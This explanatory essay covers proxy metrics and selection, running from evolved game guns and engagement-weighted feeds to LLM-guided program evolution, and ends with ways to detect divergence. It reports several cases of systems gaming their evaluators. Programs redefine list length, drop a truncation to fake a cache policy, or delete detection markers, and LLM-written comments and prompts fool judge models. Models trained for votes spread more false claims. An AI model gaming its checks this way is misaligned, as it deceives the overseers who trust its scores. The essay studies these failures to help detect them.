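One video game used evolutionary search to breed its content from records of play, but most of what we know about engagement and social value comes from systems that weren't evolved. Product teams chose the scoring rules for these systems, and engineers trained the models by gradient descent, which adjusts a model's internal numbers step by step to reduce its error.

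### Weapons bred from use

In *Automatic Content Generation in the Galactic Arms Race Video Game*, Hastings, Guha and Stanley (2009) describe an online game in which players fly spaceships and fight with guns that spray particles. A small neural network in each gun sets the velocity and colour of every particle. All guns fire bursts of the same strength, so evolution can change only the pattern. A wide, slow spray blocks incoming fire, for example, and a narrow, fast one hits distant enemies.

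Nobody has a formula for how enjoyable a gun in a game is. Togelius, Khalifa and colleagues (2023) note in *Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games* that code to judge game content is hard to write, so many designers have a program play the game and score the result, while others ask a human player. Hastings and colleagues thought that constant questions would spoil the game, so they used records of which guns people fired.

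Each player carries up to three guns. Firing one raises its fitness and lowers that of the others at the same constant rate, between limits of 1 and 1,000. When a player destroys an enemy base, a new gun appears. Four times out of five it is a mutated copy of a gun that some player is carrying, made without crossover, and guns with higher fitness are more likely to be copied. Otherwise it is random or comes from a stock that the designers chose. A new gun displays a small preview of its pattern, and it can't reproduce until somebody picks it up.

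Lowering the fitness of unused guns was meant to stop guns that need many shots from taking over, but it probably does so only in part. If a gun fires a share s of its owner's shots, its fitness changes by an average of s − (1 − s), or 2s − 1, per shot, so it rises whenever the gun fires more than half the shots. Suppose a player relies equally on two guns, but one needs three shots to do what the other does in one. The gun that needs three shots fires three-quarters of the total and gains fitness, while the other loses it.

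In about two months, the official server had 1,007 player accounts and produced 379,081 guns, of which players picked up 35 per cent. At the end, experienced players held 1,641 guns, and only 70 were the standard guns that everyone starts with. They could have gone back to a standard gun at any time, and the game rewarded them for swapping. This is good evidence that they preferred the evolved guns, but weaker evidence that they enjoyed them more, because Hastings and colleagues inferred enjoyment from use, and a player may use a dull gun because it wins.

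How often players fire a gun is still a fairly good proxy for how useful or fun it is. Players see what a gun does before taking it, and they soon find out if they chose badly. They also have few other reasons to fire it. People have more reasons to click on a social network post, since a misleading headline can get a click before the reader knows what is behind it.

### How a recommender system combines its counts

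A recommender system decides which posts or videos to show each user. It typically predicts several things the user might do with each item, then combines the predictions into one score and ranks the items by it. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, give an example from leaked TikTok documents:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × E(playtime) + w₄ × P(play)

P is a predicted probability, E is an expected amount, and each w is a weight that somebody has to choose. Suppose one post has a 10 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a comment, while another has a 4 per cent chance of a like and a 3 per cent chance of a comment. If likes and comments both have a weight of 1, the first post ranks higher, with a score of 0.11 against 0.07. If the weight of a comment is raised to 5 and the weight of a like stays at 1, the second ranks higher, with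 0.19 against 0.15. The predictions are the same, but the second weighting favours posts that people argue about.

*Multi-Task Fusion via Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Recommender Systems* (Zhang, Qi and colleagues, 2022) uses a slightly different formula for a video platform run by the Chinese company Tencent. The formula multiplies the logarithm of each prediction by a weight and adds up the results. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying the predictions, so, as in EvoFlock, one very low prediction drags down the whole score. A small constant added to each prediction softens this effect.

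Employees usually set the weights by hand, guided by user surveys, their own judgement and A/B tests, which give different versions of the system to different groups of users and compare the results. An automatic search can also set the weights. Zhang and colleagues mention grid search, which tries every combination of a few values, and Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to decide what to try next. They also mention evolution strategies, which can tune a neural network that gives each user different weights. *An End-to-End Multi-objective Ensemble Ranking Framework for Video Recommendation* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adds differential evolution, a relative of the genetic algorithm, and genetic programming, which evolves formulas or programs.

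To search for weights with an evolutionary algorithm, engineers can first save a large number of past requests, each with the videos that were available, the predictions for them and what the user did. Each candidate is a list of weights. The program scores it by ranking the saved videos again with those weights and checking how often a video the user liked ranks above one the user ignored. It keeps the best lists, mutates them and repeats. The best list from the search then goes into an A/B test, and a product team decides whether to keep it.

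Thousands of candidates can be scored on the saved data without testing any of them on users. But users reacted only to the videos that the old weights showed them. If a candidate would have shown a different video, there is no record of how they would have reacted.

Zhang and colleagues chose reinforcement learning instead, because they considered the other methods short-sighted. Their system picks weights for each user during a session and learns from the behaviour that follows. To find better settings, it tries random weights on some users and slightly altered versions of its current best weights on others. The aim is long-term satisfaction, but the reward is a weighted sum of playing time, likes, shares and similar events. The researchers weighted each event by how closely it related to later time in the app. After deployment, time in the app rose by 2.55 per cent and the rate of positive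 interactions by 9.65 per cent. Both measures are close to what the system had learned to increase, so the gains are good evidence that it learned well but much weaker evidence that users were more satisfied.

### Better offline, worse online

He and colleagues work on Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform with hundreds of millions of daily users. They replaced its hand-tuned formula with a model trained by gradient descent. Early versions did better offline on both watch time and interactions, but with real users, watch time went up and interactions went down.

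The clearest numbers come from a version without the later correction. The offline score measured how well the final ranking agreed with the system's own predictions, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose from 0.556 with the old formula to 0.678 for predicted likes, and from 0.561 to 0.680 for predicted follows. In the A/B test, likes fell by 1.6 per cent, follows by 7.9 per cent, comments by 6.7 per cent and shares by 10.8 per cent. Time in the app rose by 1.2 per cent.

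The reason is that the offline score ignored how long each video takes. He and colleagues imagine a user with 20 seconds to spend and three videos to choose from:

| Length watched (seconds) | Chance of an interaction | Chance per second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.08 |

Ranking by the chance of an interaction puts the longest video first, which fills the whole session and produces an expected 0.8 interactions. Ranking by the chance per second puts the two shorter videos first, and together they produce an expected 1.1 interactions in 15 seconds. The offline score rewarded the first ranking, but the A/B test counted interactions over the whole visit.

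Dividing each predicted interaction by the predicted watch time largely solved the problem. Likes, follows, comments and shares rose by 0.2 to 0.7 per cent in the main test, although likes fell slightly in a second part of the app. The corrected measure would also have shown in advance that the failed version was worse, since it scored 0.516 offline on likes per unit of time, compared with 0.555 for the old formula.

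A genetic algorithm that tunes weights could make the same mistake, since the explanation doesn't depend on gradient descent. The A/B test is also a limited safeguard. It revealed that an offline count had diverged from an online count, but the online count is a proxy too. Short videos, like the short meetings in the constructed example, fit more events into the same time, so they would have passed the test whether or not anyone was glad to have watched them.

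### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In 2018 Facebook changed the weights in its feed as part of a move to a new metric it called "meaningful social interactions". The company pursued this social goal by weighting counts of what people did with posts. Jonah Peretti, the head of the media company BuzzFeed, warned Facebook that the new weights helped divisive content spread and so encouraged publishers to make more of it.

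According to *Choosing the Right Weights*, leaked documents show that political parties in Europe also told Facebook's researchers that the change had "forced them to skew negative in their communications on Facebook", and that this led them towards more extreme policies. Facebook had also given every emoji reaction, including anger, five times the weight of a like. Its staff found that the weight on anger increased misinformation, toxicity and low-quality content.

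Product teams, not an evolutionary algorithm, chose these weights, but a kind of selection followed because publishers could see which posts did well and make more like them. This is closer to Goodhart's original setting than a genetic algorithm is, because the parties knew about the rule and adapted to it. They also had an interest in blaming the algorithm for their own negativity. *Choosing the Right Weights* helps explain how a count can go wrong, but it gives no sample sizes or effect sizes for the internal research, so it is a poor guide to how much damage this count did.

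Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, independently found that posts about political opponents were much more likely to be shared. This effect was stronger than the effect of emotional language, which earlier research had linked to sharing. According to a Wall Street Journal report they cite, a Facebook research team warned in 2018 that the company's algorithms "exploit the human brain's attraction to divisiveness".

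A correlation between hostility and sharing doesn't show whether ranking is at fault. People choose whom to follow, and some may want angry posts.

### What people click on and what they say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these explanations in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter (now X) users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. For comparison, the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person had chosen to follow. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see more like them. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

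Tweets from the engagement feed expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations each. After reading them, people felt somewhat worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations.

Participants rated the tweets in the engagement feed slightly higher overall than those in the comparison feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. They rated only the political tweets lower, by 0.18. Twitter's experiments had found that the engagement feed made people spend more time on the site. So interaction counts contain some information about what users want, but they are a poor guide to which political posts users want.

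Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the roughly twenty tweets each person had seen, ranking the ones they said they wanted above the rest. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but mostly because it removed tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Asking people what they want is therefore a different proxy that is also flawed, at least if the designer's goal includes exposure to opposing views.

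The study compares feeds at one moment, so it can't show what happens after months of use. A separate experiment on Facebook and Instagram followed people for up to three months and found no significant effect of the ranking algorithm on their political hostility. The experiment couldn't detect changes in what people write, which is what the European parties complained about. The algorithm also shapes the comparison feed, because it influences which accounts people discover and follow.

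*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examines why a feed might move away from its users' values. The researchers asked 715 Americans about 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition, and used a language model to judge which values appeared in the posts available to them. Posts from accounts people followed tended to match their values, with an average rank correlation of 0.30, but the values the algorithm amplified had a correlation of −0.15 with the users' own. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the Republican figure was slightly positive.

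Likes and reposts reflected people's values more closely than replies did. The correlation was between 0.22 and 0.41 for likes and reposts, but about −0.07 for Democrats' replies and 0.06 for Republicans'. People seem to like posts they agree with, and reply partly to argue. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of engagement, but X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. At that weight, replies would contribute about two-thirds of the total if every other action had a weight of 1.

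Epstein and colleagues suspect a feedback loop in which people reply to posts they object to and the algorithm then shows them more such posts. They haven't tested this causally. The evidence on replies is also thin, because apparently only about 65 of the 961 actions recorded from 149 people were replies.

Both studies examined a system with gradient-trained predictions and weights chosen by the company. A genetic algorithm that tuned the weights to maximise total engagement would use the same replies and likes, and its fitness score would count an angry reply the same as a friendly one. Neither study shows how far such a search would move the weights.

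### Language models that compete for an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) changed what gets written instead of how a platform ranks it. El and Zou trained two small language models, versions of Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. Each model wrote two messages for each product, candidate or story. Each of twenty simulated people, played by a language model with a different biography, then chose the message they preferred.

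The researchers kept whichever of the two messages won more votes and trained the model to write more like the winners. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They then tested the models on 1,024 new items per task and used another language model to look for false claims and other problems. The table shows the results of the second version. A gain of 5 points means the trained model beat the original in 55 per cent of votes.

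| Task and model | Gain in votes (points) | Problem | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.27 |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.70 | 7.23 |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.66 | 4.79 |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.78 | 5.53 |

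False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description gave no material. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article gave the toll as at least 78. But Llama's social media posts won more votes and contained less disinformation than before.

The abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it is, because it pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing from a differently trained version of Llama. The version that gained 6.3 points had a 5.7 per cent rise in misrepresentation, which is within the variation between repeated checks. The largest figure, a 189 per cent increase in disinformation, is a rise from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent of Qwen's posts.

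El and Zou repeated the experiment with a simulated audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. The gains in votes persisted, but the harms were less consistent. Some problem increased in 18 of 20 comparisons between a trained and an untrained model with the first audience, and in 13 with the second. Populist language increased clearly with both audiences, but the average change in election disinformation fell to about zero with the second.

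They also showed pairs of product descriptions to real people, who preferred those from the trained Llama model in 520 of 925 cases, or 56 per cent. That is close to the simulated result, so the model had learned something that appeals to human buyers. The false claims may have contributed to that appeal, since a buyer who sees only the description can't check it.

Of the non-evolutionary studies, this one most resembles a genetic algorithm, because it generates variants, keeps the winners and builds on them. But the training uses gradient descent, and selection is mild, since half the messages survive and the model trains on them only once. An evolutionary search over prompts could apply the same votes for hundreds of generations. El and Zou's results make it plausible that false claims would spread in such a search, but don't suggest that they always would.

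### Why use engagement at all?

A platform can't choose which post to show next from a broad goal alone, such as keeping its users entertained. According to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, a platform like Twitter gets about 400 million new posts a day, of which a user reads a few hundred. Clicks and likes arrive constantly, and the platform can collect them at no extra cost. Few people answer surveys, so it is harder to predict what a given user would say about a given post.

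Platforms also earn money from advertising, so they will resist a measure that reduces the time people spend on them. The conflict may be smaller than it looks. Milli and colleagues report that experts from seven platforms agreed that adding survey answers to a ranking can improve user retention. They also cite an experiment in which moving hostile political posts down the feed did not reduce likes and shares.

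Netflix came to rely more on what people watched than on their ratings, because it had far more data on watching. YouTube did the opposite, giving less weight to views and more to likes and dislikes, to discourage misleading titles.

*Choosing the Right Weights* offers a way to think about these choices. In its model, two producers compete to be shown first to one user, who values one item more than the other. The system's prediction for each behaviour is the sum of the item's true value, a bias specific to that behaviour, random error and whatever the producer adds by manipulation. A behaviour is "value-faithful" if the user is much more likely to do it with the better item. Without manipulation, and with independent errors, the best weight for each behaviour is proportional to

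value-faithfulness / variance of the prediction error

Suppose a survey answer differs by 0.4 between the better and the worse item, and the error in predicting it has a variance of 0.16. For clicks, the difference is 0.1 and the error variance is 0.01. Dividing each difference by its variance gives 2.5 for the survey answer and 10 for clicks, so clicks should get four times the weight, although they reveal much less about value.

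| Weight on survey | Weight on clicks | Chance that the better item comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 76% |
| 0 | 1 | 76% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 84% |

These numbers are invented, but they show why a sensible designer might rely heavily on a weak signal that is easy to predict. They also show that combining that signal with a noisy one can be better than using either alone.

Manipulation leaves producers worse off because their effort is wasted. Each puts more effort into faking a behaviour if it has a high weight or is easy to fake. In the model, both producers make the same effort, so their efforts cancel out and the user sees the same ranking as before. They would be better off if the system gave more weight to behaviours that are hard to fake. Producers waste the most effort when predictions are moderately accurate. Faking has little effect when predictions are very accurate,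 because the better item is almost sure to win, or when they are very poor, because the outcome is mostly luck.

Milli, Pierson and Garg then applied the framework to about 70 million web links shared on Facebook. The weights they calculated gave users more value than weights that ignored prediction error. These weights also reduced misinformation and raised the quality of the websites shown, although they weren't calculated to do either. This suggests that a designer can sometimes improve social outcomes by reweighting the counts a platform already has.

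The conclusion that manipulation leaves users unharmed needs more caution, because it depends on both producers finding a behaviour equally easy to fake and on each item's value staying the same however hard its producer works to attract attention. A misleading title on an otherwise unchanged video roughly fits the second condition. But the European parties said they had changed the messages themselves, which the model does not include.

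## Does the problem change when a language model writes the variants?

Random mutation suits a list of numbers, but most random edits to working code produce a program that won't run or does nothing useful. Since about 2023, researchers have been using language models for this step instead. The model reads some of the earlier candidates and writes a new one, which can be a program, a prompt, or the supporting code that connects an AI agent to its tools. The search still scores candidates and favours the high scorers.

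### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is probably the best-known system of this kind. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) follows 11 mathematicians who used it for more than 2,300 experiments over three months. The user starts a run by supplying a plain-language description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluation function that turns a candidate's output into one or more scores.

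One example is the kissing number problem, which is to find how many balls can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. The answer is 12 in three dimensions and much harder to find in higher dimensions. The starting program might place balls at random and keep those that fit. The evaluation function then runs the program, checks that no two balls overlap and counts the balls.

In each cycle, AlphaEvolve builds a prompt from the problem description and some high-scoring programs in its collection. A language model then proposes an edit. AlphaEvolve applies the edit and runs the new program, and the evaluation function scores the result. A high-scoring program can serve as an example in later prompts. A run can last several days and produce tens of thousands of programs, many of them thousands of lines long.

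A language model's edits are informed, unlike random mutations. The model has learned from a lot of code and mathematics, so it can replace one method with another in a single step, whereas random mutation would have to pass through many broken versions. Some systems also show the model how the parent failed.

A program can also interfere with the process that scores it, which EvoFlock's 15 parameters could not do because they only described a way of flocking. Dharna and colleagues collected examples from FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system that also evolves programs. Some programs altered their own input data, and others returned complex numbers to an evaluator written for real ones. One located the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to something easier to match. Alex Novikov, one of FunSearch's developers, thinks evolving code is probably more prone to such exploits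 than evolving more restricted objects.

A language model can also explain its edits, usually in code comments. A comment doesn't change what the program does, but it can influence a person or another model that reads the code to judge it.

### Redefining length

AlphaEvolve's users often encountered exploits. One mathematician reported that a program had created a new type of list and "updated the meaning of length" for it. In Python, the language AlphaEvolve uses, a program can define how an object's length is reported. If an evaluation function counts balls by checking the length of a list, a program could return a list that contains 12 balls but reports a length of 1,000. AlphaEvolve can't edit the evaluation function, but that doesn't prevent this exploit, because the function relies on a number that the program supplies.

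Before a run starts, the user can test the set-up on a small scale while a second language model looks for weaknesses. Its prompt lists exploits that the AlphaEvolve team has seen before. According to Bäuerle and colleagues, this critique caught common exploits in advance, but others still appeared regularly during the runs. One user said that when a run seemed to be going well, often "it was cheating". The mathematicians learned to run short experiments first, check the results and fix the evaluation function before starting a run of several days.

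Users can also create a mismatch between the score and the goal while trying to help the search. One mathematician wanted a small number of flat cuts that together slice every edge of a shape. A score that rewarded only complete solutions gave the search almost no guidance, so the mathematician asked about partial credit for slicing most of the edges. But the mathematician also pointed out that in this kind of problem, a 99 per cent solution can be very different from a complete one. The AlphaEvolve team suggested giving partial credit with a heavy penalty for each missed edge.

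Bäuerle and colleagues don't report how many of the 2,300 experiments produced an exploit or how many exploits the critique caught, and they acknowledge that they have limited evidence for how well tools like the critique work. Their evidence is still better than a collection of anecdotes in one respect, because the mathematicians were there to do mathematics and weren't chosen because they had a good story to tell.

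### A cache policy that discarded nothing

Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe one exploit in much more detail in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*. When a language model reads a long prompt, it stores data about every token (a word or piece of a word) in a cache, which can take up as much memory as the model itself. An eviction policy saves memory by choosing which tokens' data to discard.

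The candidates were short programs that rated the tokens in the model's cache and selected the ones to keep. Fitness was the model's score on questions about long texts after the program had cut the cache. In one set of four runs, two produced programs that kept every token when asked to discard 88 per cent of the cache. These programs scored 95.6, while the model scored 95.7 with nothing discarded. The researchers thought this looked too good, and discovered the problem by checking which tokens the programs had kept.

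The last line of each program was supposed to sort the tokens and return only the best ones. An edit had deleted the five characters that shortened the list, so the program returned every token. The evaluator measured how well the model answered, but not how many tokens remained.

When Poudel and colleagues restored the missing characters and retested both programs, one scored 68.2 and the other 27.0. Under the same conditions, the study's best policy scored 84.6 and an existing hand-designed policy scored 69.2. The drop to 27.0 probably happened because once a program keeps every token, its ratings no longer affect its fitness, so nothing in the search prevents them from getting worse.

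The same five characters disappeared again in a longer run, although comments in the code marked the selection step as off limits. The search software's default prompt to the language model didn't mention these markers, and the software applied edits to the protected code anyway. By step 1,073, the run had found a program that scored 90.7 at slightly milder compression, close to the 91.2 of the study's best policy. By step 1,264, a program that kept everything had scored about 96, and the search discarded the earlier, genuine result.

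The study also gives some evidence of how informed these edits are. In four runs of 500 steps, the language model never used any of the three signals that make up the best policy, although the code's documentation listed them. Poudel and colleagues eventually redesigned the starting program around those signals, which brought the score to about 91.2, and evolution then added about 0.2. They used a fairly small language model, and a stronger one might have explored more widely.

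### Smaller gains on new data

A program can also perform worse than hoped without exploiting anything. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. They started from a standard design and tried about 2,500 variants, using the error rate on a validation set as the fitness score.

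The final program reduced the error on separate test data from 3.53 to 2.53 per cent, closing about half the gap between the starting design and the best probe Kramár and colleagues thought possible. The gain was smaller than expected from the validation scores. They attribute this partly to luck, since training the same probe from a different random start gives a different error, and they reduced the problem by training each candidate several times. The test data also differed from the validation data on purpose, so luck may not account for the whole shortfall.

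The search did not score the probes on jailbreaks, which are requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards. The table shows results for two kinds of jailbreak and for attacks hidden in very long prompts.

| Probe | Overall test error (%) | Attacks missed in long prompts (%) | Known jailbreaks missed (%) | Attacks rewritten as stories missed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting design | 3.53 | 87.9 | 2.4 | 43.4 |
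| Early evolved program | 2.87 | 7.8 | 42.3 | 28.1 |
| Final evolved program | 2.53 | 4.8 | 11.3 | 27.6 |

The evolved programs missed many more of the known jailbreaks than the starting design did, but fewer of the attacks rewritten as stories. So the search worsened one outcome that the score left out and improved another, as we would expect from the Price equation if the two are related to the score in different ways.

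The team ran into a more familiar failure when it used AlphaEvolve to write jailbreak prompts for testing. Some candidates made the prompt so long that it crashed the server, and the evaluator counted a missing response as a success. A five-in-a-row program won in much the same way in 1997, by crashing its opponents. The team largely solved the problem by counting a missing response as a failure.

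### Evolving an agent's supporting code

An agent built on a language model depends heavily on its harness, the code that gives the model its instructions, runs its tools and decides what it sees next. In *Evo-Bench*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether nine language models could each improve the harness of another, unchanged model. Each began with a very basic harness and could revise it up to 20 times in 48 hours. It saw the results on 160 tasks in web research, office work and general assistance. Huang and colleagues then scored the last version on 448 tasks not used in the search. The search follows a single line of revisions and has no population, so it resembles a genetic algorithm less closely than AlphaEvolve does.

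All nine models improved the harness on the unseen tasks. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, raised the score from 29.7 to 46.3, close to the 47.5 scored by a combination of human-built harnesses. A fitness score based on 160 visible tasks was therefore a good proxy for performance on similar new ones. Huang and colleagues criticise the models for making superficial edits and giving up early, but do not describe any model exploiting the scoring.

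The overall score hides uneven results. GPT-5.6 Sol's harness gained about 33 points on web research but only 3 on office work. In an extra test where a different model did the tasks, Qwen3.7-Max's revisions raised the overall score from 38.0 to 42.7, while the general assistance score fell from 73.4 to 46.9. A designer who looked only at the overall score would have accepted that harness as an improvement.

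Scores on the visible tasks also overstated how well the models did on unseen ones. Huang and colleagues recorded each model's best score so far after every revision and averaged these scores over the run. For all nine models, this average was higher than the final score on unseen tasks, even though it included the early versions. For GLM-5.2, the two figures were 51.0 and 43.5. Part of the gap may come from harmful late revisions, since the final test used the last version rather than the best. The best visible score also benefits from luck, and some revisions may have suited only the visible tasks. With one run per model, it's hard to say how much each contributed.

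The Darwin Gödel Machine, first described in 2025, is closer to standard evolution because it keeps an archive of coding agents that rewrite their own code. Its developers reported scoring agents on how rarely the agents made up the results of tools they had not used. One agent got a perfect score without fixing the underlying problem, by removing the markers that the evaluator used to detect made-up results.

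### Evaluators that read text

A short piece of code can check whether two balls overlap but not whether a conversation was helpful, so designers who want to score social behaviour often use a language model as the evaluator. This gives the search something new to exploit, the evaluator's sensitivity to wording.

Dharna and colleagues describe a system called ACES that was building a varied collection of programming puzzles. One language model wrote the puzzles, and another read each puzzle and labelled the skills it required. In a test that began with only three puzzles, the first model started adding comments that listed several advanced skills as necessary, even when the code was simple and unrelated to those skills. The second model copied the skills into its labels, so the collection looked much more varied than it was. The developers fixed this by showing the labelling model only the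 code.

In another case from the same paper, researchers used an evolutionary search to find prompts that would draw unsafe answers from a language model. The search also found prompts that fooled the model scoring the answers, so the collection filled up with prompts that didn't work. The researchers replaced the scoring model with a judge that compared candidates with each other, which was harder to fool. This makes sense, since a strange prompt that gets an extreme score on its own may look less impressive beside one that works. But a comparison is still a proxy, like the votes between two messages in *Moloch's Bargain*.

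### Breeding difficult users

Developers often test customer-service agents on simulated users, but language models make unusually patient and cooperative customers. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) used a genetic search to evolve more difficult ones, with an explicit rule to protect the goal.

Each candidate is a prompt that tells a simulated user what tactics to use. The program runs conversations between this user and the agent, and gives each conversation the score

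−(share of sub-tasks completed) − 5 × (1 if the conversation is invalid, 0 otherwise)

A prompt's fitness is its average score. The best prompts become parents, and a language model rewrites them after reading excerpts from their conversations and a list of what went wrong. The search does not use crossover. It is small, with four rounds and 20 conversations for each task.

Without the penalty, the easiest way to make an agent fail would be to simulate a customer who never gives an order number or who wants something different from what the task specifies. A conversation is therefore valid only if the user provides all necessary information, keeps pursuing the original goal and behaves plausibly. Another language model decides whether each conversation meets these conditions.

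In a single conversation, the penalty always outweighs the reward, because a valid conversation scores at least −1 and an invalid one at most −5. Averaging over several conversations weakens the penalty a little. Suppose that one prompt always produces valid conversations in which the agent completes 60 per cent of the sub-tasks, for a fitness of −0.6. A second prompt makes the agent fail completely, but one conversation in ten is invalid and scores −5, so its average fitness is −0.5, higher than the first prompt's.

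The most common of the effective tactics the search found was to release information in stages, for example by mentioning a constraint only after the agent had made an offer. On retail tasks, the chance of succeeding four times out of four fell from 32 to 10 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 30 to 11 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The judge accepted every first attempt at these conversations, compared with 96 per cent for ordinary simulated users.

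That perfect record should be treated with some caution, because the same kind of judgement was part of the fitness score. Sharma and colleagues had two people check 100 conversations drawn from across the experiments. The judge agreed with them fairly well overall, and its most common mistake was to reject conversations they found acceptable, which is safer than approving bad ones. However, the published result doesn't show how accurate the judge was on the most heavily selected prompts, where mistaken approvals would be most likely to accumulate. The agent's success was a firmer measure, since ordinary code checked whether it had made the right booking or exchange. Sharma and colleagues warn that a search might exploit a judge model if tasks had no such check.

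### Finding loopholes in social rules

A regulation resembles a fitness function because it sets measurable conditions that stand in for what its drafters wanted. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, built 72 simulated settings with such rules. For 32 of them, they took a real regulation and removed the amendments that had closed its known loopholes. A language model, which was not asked to look for loopholes, then proposed plans that would score well under the rules. Each loophole it found was then prohibited.

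In the main experiment, reinforcement learning, which changed the model's weights, found 61 per cent of the known loopholes. An evolutionary search, in which an unchanged model combined and mutated earlier plans, found 53 per cent. Sampling the same number of plans all at once found 54 per cent. Evolution found loopholes sooner than sampling did, but no more in total. The historical loopholes were public knowledge, so some may have been in the model's training data.

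A separate model rated the plans from 1 to 4. Plans from the evolutionary search scored 2.9 for severity and 1.9 for feasibility, while those from reinforcement learning scored 1.9 and 2.8. Liu and colleagues suspect that the evolved plans seemed severe because they relied on invented details about institutions. If so, some of them exploited loopholes that exist only in the simulation. One setting rewards social-media engagement, but there Liu and colleagues highlight a comparison between reinforcement learning and repeated prompting, which doesn't show how evolutionary search performs.

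### New failures, or old ones sooner?

Most of these exploits have precedents from before language models, such as the evolved program that deleted the correct answers. Random mutation could also have removed five characters from the cache programs. The misleading comment is the clearest novelty, because it could not have worked on an evaluator that only ran the code. But the language model in ACES didn't need to intend any deception, because misleading comments will spread if the puzzles containing them fill more places in the collection and then serve as examples.

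Language models plausibly find exploits sooner than random mutation does, because they can draw on information about how tests and programming libraries usually work. But none of these studies ran both against the same flawed evaluator. The nearest comparison comes from reinforcement learning. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent, trained with a reward based on a language model's judgements of progress, that had to find a character called the Oracle deep in the dungeons of the game NetHack. The agent stayed on the first level and ate a mould that causes hallucinations, which make monsters look like random other characters. When one of them looked like the Oracle, the game's scoring code recorded a success. Earlier methods tested on the same task had not found this trick, and the researchers suspected that the language model's guidance had led the agent to explore more widely.

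Dharna and colleagues conclude that language models "supercharge" existing failures. Their evidence is again a set of chosen anecdotes, so it doesn't show how often this happens. In Evo-Bench, capable models made hundreds of edits and mostly produced genuine improvements, perhaps because the scoring was hard to reach from the code they could change.

Language models may also make exploits more repetitive. Two of the four cache runs ended with the same characters missing, as did the longer run. The runs were not very independent, because they all used similar starting code and a similar language model. A designer who repeats a search and gets the same surprising champion each time could easily mistake the effect of these similarities for independent confirmation.

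Poudel and colleagues recommend stronger models because they expect a model that reasons well to leave protected code alone even when the software doesn't enforce the rule. Dharna and colleagues, by contrast, expect more capable systems to find more ways around such limits. Neither paper compares weak and strong models on the same flawed evaluator, though the experiment would need fairly few resources.

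## How can the divergence be detected?

A proxy can diverge from the goal without producing a suspicious score or strange behaviour. To detect this, a designer needs evidence that selection does not use. Most ways of getting that evidence require far fewer resources than the search itself.

### Record a held-out measure

The most direct method is to measure the goal, or something closer to it than the fitness score, in every generation without using the result for selection. For boids scored on the distance to their nearest neighbour, this held-out measure could be the number of separate groups at the end of a flight. The designer plots both this measure and fitness for each generation. If fitness keeps rising while the flock splits into more and more groups, selection has started to favour something other than the goal, and the graph shows roughly when that began.

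It helps to measure the best candidate and a few others drawn at random. The best candidate is the one the designer would keep, but its results alone are noisy. The random sample shows how far a flaw has spread through the population.

If the designer can calculate the held-out measure from the simulations that already produce the fitness score, it requires only extra storage. Otherwise each measurement takes an extra simulation. Calvez and Hutzler's example of a two-week run had 2,000 evaluations of ten minutes each, so one extra evaluation per generation would add 5 per cent, or about 17 hours. Five extra evaluations would add 25 per cent, or 5 per cent if done only every fifth generation. Measures that need human judges take far more resources.

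This method catches only failures that affect the held-out measure. For example, counting groups reveals a split flock but not a motionless one. A measure taken in the same simulator also shares the simulator's faults, so Karl Sims's twitching swimmers would have scored very well on any measure of distance travelled. Even so, a second measure can expose a problem the designer didn't expect. Charles Ofria found one when he noticed that his digital organisms were replicating faster outside their test.

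### When a falling correlation means nothing

A designer who has both sets of numbers may want to know how well they correlate among the best candidates, since those are the ones that matter. The correlation will nearly always be lower there than in the whole population, and a designer can easily mistake this drop for divergence.

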